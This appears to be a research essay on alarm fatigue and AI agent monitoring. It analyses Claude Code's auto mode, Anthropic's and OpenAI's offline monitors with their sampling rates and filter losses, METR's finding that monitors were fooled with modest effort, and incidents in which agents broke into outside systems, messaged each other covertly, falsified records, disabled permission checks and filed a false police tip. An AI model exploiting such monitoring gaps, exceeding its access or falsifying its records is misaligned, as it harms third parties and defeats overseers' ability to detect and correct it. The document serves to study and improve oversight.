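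Part of the gap between 81% and 17% exists because the classifier never checks edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When agents had to clean up leftover files and the usual command-line tool was missing, they often edited the files that record the system's state instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in these tasks. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. That works for ordinary source code, but restoring an old copy may not undo what a running system has already done with the edited file.

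The rest of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones (a miss rate of 70.3%) and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from doubt about what the user had authorised, and every request in AmPermBench leaves that unclear. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not consider the two results contradictory. They published in April 2026, before Anthropic announced the changes that followed Apollo's attacks.

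Moving the threshold would not solve this problem. If a classifier cannot distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, lowering the threshold blocks more of both at about the same rate. For ambiguous requests, the user would have to say more clearly what the agent may do, or the agent would have to ask.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as web pages. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. Auto-review, a similar gate in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, made a clearer difference. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released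 a new version of the gate.

### Anthropic's offline monitors

Anthropic also runs offline monitors on the agents its employees use. In February 2026, an AI model examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of the staff, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The model also read the earlier steps of each trajectory, so it covered more than 10% of all actions. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positives, and a third step condensed the remaining transcripts into summaries. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

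That is one transcript for every 500 flags. If the researcher had chosen transcripts at random, a true alert would have had a 0.2% chance of being read in full, so the system depended heavily on the filter and the summaries. Anthropic had tested only the first model, not the filter. That model caught 91% of 187 subtle synthetic attacks, 98% and 100% of the attacks in two smaller sets, and all five attacks that staff had written into real trajectories. So 91% of the subtle attacks got as far as the filter, but the share of those that reached the researcher is unknown.

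By July, Anthropic had expanded the system and was reporting more about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's August description at length. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, gives the sampling rates. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and another also reads what the agent receives.

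| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
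| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor that reads inputs also checks everything the first monitor flags. It covers more text than its sampling rates suggest, because the input to a late step includes the steps before it. The security blog reports that this monitor reads roughly half of the text from common agent software at some point.

Coverage is much lower elsewhere. A monitor that samples 0.2% of traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of sampling a single dangerous action, and an 18% chance of sampling at least one of 100 separate dangerous actions. According to the security blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all involved traffic sampled at this rate. An agent that knew the rates could choose where to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps and that there are simple ways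 to disable the monitoring. When staff asked Anthropic's models to guess the most important weaknesses, their answers did not include these.

A second stage filters the flags from both monitors, and people then read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate some of them. thezvi reports that the filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. For example, if a monitor flags 91% of attacks and the filter keeps 45% of those, only 41% of attacks reach a reader. GovAI had found this kind of figure missing from Anthropic's earlier reports.

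Such a filter could still be worth having. Without it, there would be 185 false alerts for every true one, and a reviewer who can read 50 trajectories would probably never reach a true one. As thezvi argues, losing true alerts at random may be tolerable, since an agent that misbehaves repeatedly would eventually be caught. If each attempt has a 41% chance of reaching a reviewer, at least one of five attempts would get through 93% of the time. Losses that follow a pattern are much more dangerous, because the filter could discard the same kind of attack every time.

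### OpenAI's monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, as well as its reasoning. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same trajectories, which reduces the risk that a model will fail to report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. It sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

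The 99.9% coverage figure applied only to coding agents, and a monitor that covers that much traffic can still miss most of the dangerous activity in it. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use and the main training runs, and had not covered every training or test run in which a model could use tools. It has since required monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models.

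In the August system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case is escalated. These investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

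Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Alarm fatigue would therefore have a different effect than it does in a hospital. A nurse who does not answer an alarm leaves the patient without help, whereas an OpenAI team that follows the rule and cannot finish its review stops the run. Too many alerts would cause needless pauses, which are expensive enough that staff might feel pressure to declare an alert false too quickly. OpenAI's August account does not give the number of these alerts or the share that proved false.

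When OpenAI's trajectory monitor pauses a long-running agent's session, the employee using the agent decides whether to continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which a long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity.

One of these "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no damage. In another, the model connected to its user's machines without good reason and tried but failed to connect to colleagues' machines. A company that counts an action as minor because it failed will understate its miss rate for serious actions.

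OpenAI deliberately made the first version of this monitor conservative, then tuned it to interrupt people less. Hospitals make the same decision when they widen alarm limits. The company aimed to reduce interruptions without weakening the safeguards, and it reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It does not publish interruption or miss rates from before and after the tuning, so outsiders cannot check whether the second version misses more.

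Outside developers who build agents on OpenAI's models can receive alerts too. OpenAI monitors every request to the models concerned that comes through its Responses API, a developer interface. But it can stop the agent only if the developer's software uses certain methods to link one request to the next. Otherwise, the developer can receive an alert while the agent keeps working. This monitor does not cover requests made through another interface, Chat Completions.

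Even when an alert arrives promptly, it contains little information. The first message holds only an identification number. The developer's software then retrieves the affected request's number and sometimes a category of concern, which may be missing if the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. A field can show that OpenAI has registered a block, but this does not confirm that the agent has stopped. Someone must then search the company's own records to work out what happened. The nurses in the 2015 video study had a similar problem when their phones displayed only a room number and the word "monitor". Reviewers who must investigate every alert from scratch can handle fewer of them and cannot easily tell which to open first.

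### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored their agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on monitoring. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and people or agents could disable or fool them.

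One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR believes monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a model would have had trouble planning such an attack without leaving similar notes.

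Readers cannot use METR's public account to rank the four companies or to tell whether "variable quality" means one weak system or three. Each company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

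METR's reassurance about planning holds only while models have to write out their reasoning. Anthropic's output-only monitor and OpenAI's automated investigators both read that reasoning, so they would become less useful if models could solve hard problems without writing it out. Claude Code's classifier does not use the reasoning, so it can still block a harmful action by a model that hides its intentions, but it can miss a harmful plan that is visible in the reasoning when the model's actions look harmless.

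### What the companies disclose

The table brings together the main figures. GovAI reported the comparison with employees' own flags.

| Monitor | What it covers | What reaches a person | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions outside the allow-lists | The session's user, after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | 17% of 52 real actions; 7% of synthetic attacks after changes |
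| Anthropic's offline monitor, February 2026 | At least 10% of edits and commands for over 90% of staff | Summaries and about 20 transcripts a week | First model missed 9% of subtle synthetic attacks; filter untested |
| Anthropic's offline monitors, August 2026 | 0.02% to 100%, depending on the traffic | About 50 trajectories a week | Filter lost most true positives in two cases |
| OpenAI's internal coding monitor, March 2026 | 99.9% of coding traffic | More serious cases, within 30 minutes | Monitor flagged everything employees had flagged |
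| OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents | Whole trajectories | The session's user, when the monitor pauses it | Replays of known cases; remaining misses judged minor |
| OpenAI's training and testing monitor, August 2026 | All runs with tools for more capable models | Most serious alerts, with 30 minutes to rule out danger | No rate given |
| OpenAI's alerts to outside developers | Some interfaces and models | Alerts with little detail, sometimes after the action | No rate given |

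None of these figures shows how long a reviewer spends on an alert, what share of alerts are true, or how often reviewers dismiss a true one. OpenAI's 30-minute limits are commitments and targets, not measured review times. Most of the evidence on misses comes from synthetic attacks or known cases. The 52 actions in Anthropic's test were real, but people had already noticed all of them.

Outsiders therefore cannot measure alarm fatigue among these reviewers. The clearest published sign of overload comes from a related task, reviewing training environments. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the monitors flagged.

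The people who read Anthropic's offline alerts may not be overloaded. If each trajectory takes half an hour to review, 50 a week would take 25 hours, which one person could manage. If the number of flags doubled, the reviewers could still read 50 a week, and the filter would discard a larger share. On a hospital ward, excess alarms reach the nurses, who may respond late, whereas Anthropic's filter could remove excess flags before anyone saw them, without slowing the reviewers' response times.

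The rarity of real sabotage is probably a bigger problem for these reviewers than the number of trajectories they read. Anthropic reported in February that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage risks it was looking for. A reviewer who reads 20 or 50 trajectories a week without finding serious sabotage sees even fewer targets than participants in most laboratory experiments on rare events. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that reviewer would recognise the first real case. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate after reading them, which would help outsiders judge this.

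## Case reports: alerts that were ignored, dismissed or never raised

A dangerous action can go unnoticed because no monitor is checking the agent's work, or because the monitor raises no alert. An alert may also never reach anyone who can act on it, or a person may see it and dismiss it. Alarm fatigue can explain why someone left an alert unopened or wrongly dismissed it, but not why no alert was raised.

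### Hospital deaths

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital after his heart slowed over about 20 minutes and then stopped. The Boston Globe reported that someone had switched off the crisis alarm on his bedside monitor. Lower-level warnings still sounded at the nurses' station and appeared on hallway signs, but the ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing or seeing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to his death.

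The disabled alarm was a gap in coverage, because the most urgent signal never sounded. The missed warnings look more like alarm fatigue, although some of the nurses may have been out of earshot or busy with other patients. Fatigue could also explain the disabled alarm, since people switch off devices that keep interrupting them. The hospital later removed the option to turn off the crisis alarm, which closes the gap but doesn't reduce the number of other warnings.

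The Joint Commission issued an alert to hospitals about alarm safety in April 2013. The Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The Commission identified alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. It also listed alarm limits that did not suit the patient, too few staff, poor training, faulty equipment, alarms that staff could not hear everywhere, and alarms that someone had wrongly turned off.

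We can't calculate a rate from these numbers, because hospitals report such events voluntarily. If they report one event in ten, the true total was 980, and if they report one in a hundred, it was 9,800. The database also doesn't count the alarms that staff answered in time. Deaths are probably over-represented, because hospitals have little reason to report a missed alarm that harmed nobody, so we can't conclude that four in five missed alarms are fatal. A rise in reports could mean more failures or more willingness to admit them.

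The causes are uncertain too. After a death, investigators know which alarm mattered, but the nurse heard it among many others. It is easy to blame alarm fatigue for any unanswered alarm on a noisy ward, even one that a nurse missed because three patients needed help at once.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's review of its training environments is the clearest published case of reviewers at an AI company wrongly dismissing flags. Anthropic automatically checks all of these simulated tasks, before and during training, for defects such as reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task. A person ruled on every flag, and by spring 2026 this process could not keep up with the number of new environments.

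In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix and brought them back only after fixing them.

Anthropic does not explain why reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives. The reviewers may have been rushing or have learned to distrust a system that was often wrong. Some cases may also have been hard to judge. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to say where cheating begins. People can also dismiss a valid flag because they rarely see a real problem, but that explanation is weaker here than it would be in a search for sabotage, because defects were fairly common.

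Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should help if reviewers had been applying a loose standard, but if they were overloaded, it could make things worse because each flag would take longer to examine. The company also expects to work with the people who build the environments to make its flags more precise, which would reduce reviewers' workload.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, to find out what such defects can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its security incidents in 2026.

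The link between the dismissed flags and those incidents is still weak. A model trained on 80 defective environments has much more exposure to defects than one trained on a few that got past reviewers. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic also found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. That reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it.

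### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July |
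| 27 June | Security tool raised an alert about network scanning | On-call responders | They traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared service failed | Incident responders | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | Security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Security responders | They stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

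The alert on 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the breach. Alarm fatigue usually means that people don't respond to alerts, but the responders investigated this one and found its source. They may still have received so many harmless alerts that this one seemed routine, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they handled. Or they may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, since it was meant to measure hacking ability.

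On 5 July, OpenAI acted much more forcefully but dealt with only part of the problem. Responders removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes that the agents had used. The leaders deciding whether it was safe to restart the tests did not know about the message board, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both seen agents communicating on it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

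The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI describes no alert in those three days that revealed it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned different actions inside OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

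OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the company's earlier monitoring of this kind had focused on coding agents. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and learning what to look for. The security team would also have had to act on the page. In June, people received an alert two weeks ahead and let the run continue.

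OpenAI's rule of pausing any activity that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes may therefore make more difference than the new monitor. The responders in June had established that the alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if it had applied. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, which would protect against staff being tired or absent.

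Outsiders have not checked this history of alerts. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working inside OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see its technical report before publication.

The two accounts also seem to conflict on whether agents falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. A monitor that reads altered logs could miss an action. OpenAI adds that the agents were very open about these attempts in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have had another chance to detect them.

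### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to a letter to Anthropic from US congressman Greg Casar (2026), the company began reviewing its test transcripts two days later. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left internet access open. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

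That review, which was meant to find overlooked incidents, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to help search for these transcripts, and the search missed a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering material for METR's investigation, and found a fourth incident that the review had missed. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

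Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to a serious incident. Reading every flagged transcript at five minutes each would have taken about 767,000 hours, or more than 350 people working full time for a year. A search of this size is possible only if software makes nearly all the decisions. The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude recognises serious incidents, and finding four known cases again does not show what share of unknown cases it would catch.

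Nobody noticed the incidents earlier, most likely because monitoring coverage was thin. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap in coverage was outside partners' tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert.

A monitor might still have missed these incidents. Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the three it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The security classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. But new offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The model had repeatedly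 reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. More reviewers would not have helped in that case, because the monitors would have raised no alert for them to review.

Human error is also possible, since someone could have seen a warning and ignored it. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He wrote that Anthropic's August reply did not answer these questions. Until Anthropic answers them, thin coverage remains the best explanation.

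### Deleted jobs and a false police tip

Some harm is obvious without a monitor. The security blog's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were missing.

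Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The monitoring gap delayed detection and made the cause harder to establish. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive systems.

A less visible action can go undiscovered for much longer. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had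 never reached them.

Because the tip was labeled as spam, investigators did not waste time on it, but nobody at the police department noticed that an AI model was sending in false information. The 81 days may include time Anthropic spent investigating after it found the tip, so the figure may overstate how long detection took. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal. Such actions can be hard to discover because they break nothing that anyone is using.

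Turning off a monitor can also turn off the records that would reveal the gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so no flags reached a reviewer and nobody could see that any were missing. A later search of the stored transcripts found no worrying misuse. The case involved people using models rather than agents acting alone, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way, so a day with no alerts may mean either that nothing happened or that the monitor is off.

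### Coverage gaps and overloaded people

These accounts describe eight failures involving agents or their training, counting Anthropic's four break-ins separately. Gaps in monitoring coverage best explain five of them, the four break-ins and the deleted jobs. OpenAI's breach involved both thin monitoring and people who saw warnings but didn't stop the tests. With the training environments, monitors raised flags, but people wrongly dismissed some of them. The published accounts do not explain why the false police tip took so long to come to light.

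Direct evidence of overload exists only for the training environments, and even there Anthropic does not say that overload caused the dismissals. So none of the eight failures is a proven case of alarm fatigue. But these incidents cannot show how common fatigue is, because two companies chose to disclose them and, like the Joint Commission's 98 events, they are not a random sample.

Companies are probably more likely to find gaps in monitoring coverage than mistakes by tired reviewers. An engineer can list the systems that no monitor covers, but a wrongly dismissed alert is usually recorded as a false positive, just like a correctly dismissed one, so someone has to review the case again to find the mistake. Anthropic's wide search looked for dangerous actions in transcripts, not for mistakes in old review decisions.

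Companies may also be reluctant to disclose how their staff behaved. OpenAI says it is still examining the working practices that shaped its response, and it has not published how many alerts its on-call staff were handling in June. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether staff made a mistake because they were tired or made it despite having plenty of time.

Alarm fatigue may have caused some of the gaps in monitoring. In Boston, someone had switched off an alarm, and many programmers have turned off Claude Code's approval prompts. The old instructions that let Anthropic's agents skip permission checks may have begun as a way to avoid tiresome requests, though nobody has published evidence of that. When harm follows, an investigator would record that no monitor was running, even if people had turned it off because it interrupted them too often.

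Overload could also become more common as companies close the gaps in their monitoring, because newly monitored systems can add to the alerts that reviewers must handle. Both companies have greatly expanded their monitoring since these incidents. Anthropic's human reviewers fell behind on training environments, all of which the company was already checking automatically by the spring of 2026.

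## Setting thresholds, tiers and escalation routes for agent monitors

A company with an agent monitor has to work out how many alerts its reviewers can read, which alerts they should get, and what happens when nobody answers. The table lists the steps in order. A step marked "inferred" rests on calculation or on evidence from laboratories, factories or airports, because nobody has tested it on people who review agents.

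| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Work out how many alerts reviewers can read properly | Inferred |
| Measure the monitor's error rates on the company's own traffic | Measured on agents and in hospitals, where error rates changed with the work or the patients |
| Block dangerous actions automatically where a gate can stop them | Measured on agents |
| Set a stricter threshold for alerts that go to people | Inferred |
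| Sort alerts by possible harm, reversibility and time left to act | Inferred, with weak support from hospitals' tiered drug warnings |
| Name an owner and a timed backup | Inferred; hospitals do this but have not shown that it speeds up responses |
| Group repeated alerts | Measured in hospitals, where clinicians rarely changed their minds about a repeated warning |
| Send the context with the alert | Measured on agents |
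| Plant test cases and audit decisions | Inferred, mainly from airports |

### How many alerts a team can read

A team's capacity is the time it has for reviewing divided by the time one alert takes. For example, if two reviewers each spend four hours a day on alerts and need 12 minutes to read one properly, the team can review 40 a day.

Process plants and software companies have published limits that follow the same logic. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the limits from EEMUA 191, an engineering guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, which leaves time to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. An average above two in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood.

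Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift for the engineers who keep the company's services running. An incident takes about six hours on average, including the repair and a written review.

An operator at the industrial limit handles 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, at 10 minutes each, while the Google engineer handles two incidents, at six hours each, so both limits fill the whole shift. Neither limit comes from an experiment that found when people start to miss things, so a company should treat such a limit as a maximum and measure how long its own reviewers take.

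The industrial limit works out at 144 alarms a day, but many plants have exceeded it. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 for oil and gas, 1,500 for petrochemicals and 2,000 for power. Under Google's rules, engineers overloaded with alerts can, in extreme cases, hand them back to the software's developers until the software improves. A company could do the same with an agent that produces too many alerts, which would give the team running it a reason to fix it.

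### A million actions and 40 places in the queue

The company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A quick check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. A careful check then examines whatever the quick check flags, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two checks make independent errors, the numbers are:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
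|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the quick check | 9.5 | about 50,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 8.6 | about 500 |

This would be a very good monitor. It flags 0.05% of harmless actions overall, compared with 0.4% for Anthropic's two-stage filter, which would produce about 4,000 false alerts here. Even so, reviewers would receive about 509 alerts a day and could read only 40.

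The true figure could also be worse, because the careful check is more likely to wrongly flag actions that the quick check has already wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, there would be 2,500 false alerts. The company should therefore test the careful check on actions that the quick check has flagged, since testing it on ordinary traffic would understate its rate of false alerts.

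With 8.6 true alerts, a queue of 40 has room for about 31 false ones, so the careful check would need a false positive rate near 0.06%. A better model might achieve that without losing sensitivity, but raising the threshold would reduce sensitivity. If the scores follow the normal curves used to calculate d′, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.06% this way would lower the careful check's sensitivity from 90% to about 64%, and reviewers would receive about 6 true alerts and 30 false ones.

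The number of alerts hardly depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If only one action in the million were dangerous, reviewers would still receive about 501 alerts. A company can therefore set its threshold according to how many alerts its reviewers can handle, without knowing the base rate. It does need the base rate to judge whether the monitor is worth its cost.

The next table compares four ways to deal with the excess. It assumes that reviewers miss true alerts at the rates found in the search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which were 30% when about 1% of items were targets and 16% when 10% were. Agent reviewers may have different miss rates, but they will certainly miss some true alerts.

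| Option | Alerts people read | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 36 | 4.9 (3.9 by the monitor, 1.0 by reviewers) | More misses by the monitor |
| Automatic block, and the agent may retry | None | 1.4, or 2.7 if every blocked agent repeats its attempt once | About 500 needless blocks |
| Random sample of the 509 alerts | 40 | 9.5 (nearly all unread) | Most true alerts wasted |
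| More reviewers | 509 | 4.0 (1.4 by the monitor, 2.6 by reviewers) | 26 reviewers instead of 2 |

Hiring 24 more reviewers catches only about one more dangerous action a day than the stricter threshold does, because reviewers who see so few true alerts miss more of them. Reviewing a random sample of alerts is a poor way to catch dangerous actions, but it gives a fair estimate of the share of alerts that are true. Reviewing only the 40 highest-scoring alerts amounts to a stricter threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* suggests ranking alerts by the expected benefit of review instead. Reviewers could then see a possibly harmful command on a live customer database before a near-certain but trivial mistake.

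Automatic blocking misses the fewest dangerous actions and also prevents the harm, which a reviewer may find only after it has happened. The figure for retries assumes that the monitor has the same, independent chance of missing the second attempt as the first. If agents usually respond to a block by trying something safer, the true number of misses will be closer to 1.4.

The best design for this company uses two thresholds. The gate blocks all 509 flagged actions and lets the agent try another way. Only the 36 with the highest scores also go to a person, who finds out why the agent attempted them. If a tired reviewer misjudges one of these alerts, the gate has already stopped the action. An offline monitor doesn't block actions, so reviewers' mistakes matter much more for traffic that has no other monitor.

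### Evidence from security analysts

Security analysts have long worked with far more alerts than they can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million alerts sent to a nine-person security team at an American supercomputing centre. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Since 2020, the centre has automatically blocked some network addresses without involving an analyst.

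Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not have been detected from those alerts, even if someone had read them all. A company that spends its whole budget on reviewing agent alerts could likewise neglect actions that its monitor does not cover.

At least 49% of the centre's alerts were "benign triggers", meaning correct detections with a legitimate explanation. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts had blamed these for most of their false alarms. A more accurate detector would not remove them, because it would still lack information about what the organisation allows. The same is true of an alert about a branch deletion that the user wanted.

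Experiments give some idea of what filtering would achieve. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers judged simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86% were. The typical participant in both groups caught about 85% of the true alerts, but the group with more false alerts took 40% longer. That group also caught fewer true alerts on average, 69% compared with 78%. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference.

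The volunteers with more false alerts also had lower precision. Typically, 33% of the alerts they passed on were true, compared with 80% in the other group. This doesn't show that their judgement got worse, because they also had fewer true alerts to find. If both groups had wrongly passed on 20% of the false alerts, precision would still have been about 36% in their group, which had seven true alerts, and 80% in the other, which had 25.

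*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. By Bono's calculation, analysts who read only the emails that the AI had flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the other emails, and the rest came from seeing the AI's verdicts and explanations. The estimate uses a set of emails on which the AI made no mistakes. With a less accurate AI and more malicious emails, the gain fell from 6.5 times to about three.

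Bono also gave some malicious emails a false "not malicious" label. Analysts who saw the label missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI help missed 17%. Filtering saves a great deal of time, but a person who checks what the filter passed should not see its label first.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies of AI tools for screening security alerts and found that only a few had tested the tools in real operations. Most used public test data, which cannot show whether a tool keeps working as attackers and networks change.

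### Four responses

A monitor's score shows how likely an action is to be dangerous. It does not show how much damage the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, or how long there is to act. Those three facts should decide the response:

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block at once and page someone | Severe, hard to reverse, and about to happen or spread | An agent tries to send passwords to an outside server |
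| Page someone | Severe and already under way, but quick action can limit the damage | An agent has deleted live data, and the only backup expires tonight |
| Queue for the day | Serious, but someone can reverse it or the agent is safely paused | An agent has overwritten a shared branch, and a copy exists |
| Log and sample | Minor and easy to reverse | An agent has installed an unnecessary package on a test machine |

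Blocking an action and alerting a person are separate decisions. The gate can block a minor action without alerting anyone, log it and let the agent retry.

The command to delete remote branches could fall into several of these tiers, even if its score stays the same. If the gate stops it, the alert can wait in the day's queue. If an offline monitor finds it after it has run, the alert can still wait if the server keeps deleted branches for a month, but the monitor needs to page someone if the server will erase them in an hour.

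An attempt belongs in the tier for the harm it could have done, even if it failed. The process-ending command that OpenAI rated as low severity timed out, but a similar command might succeed.

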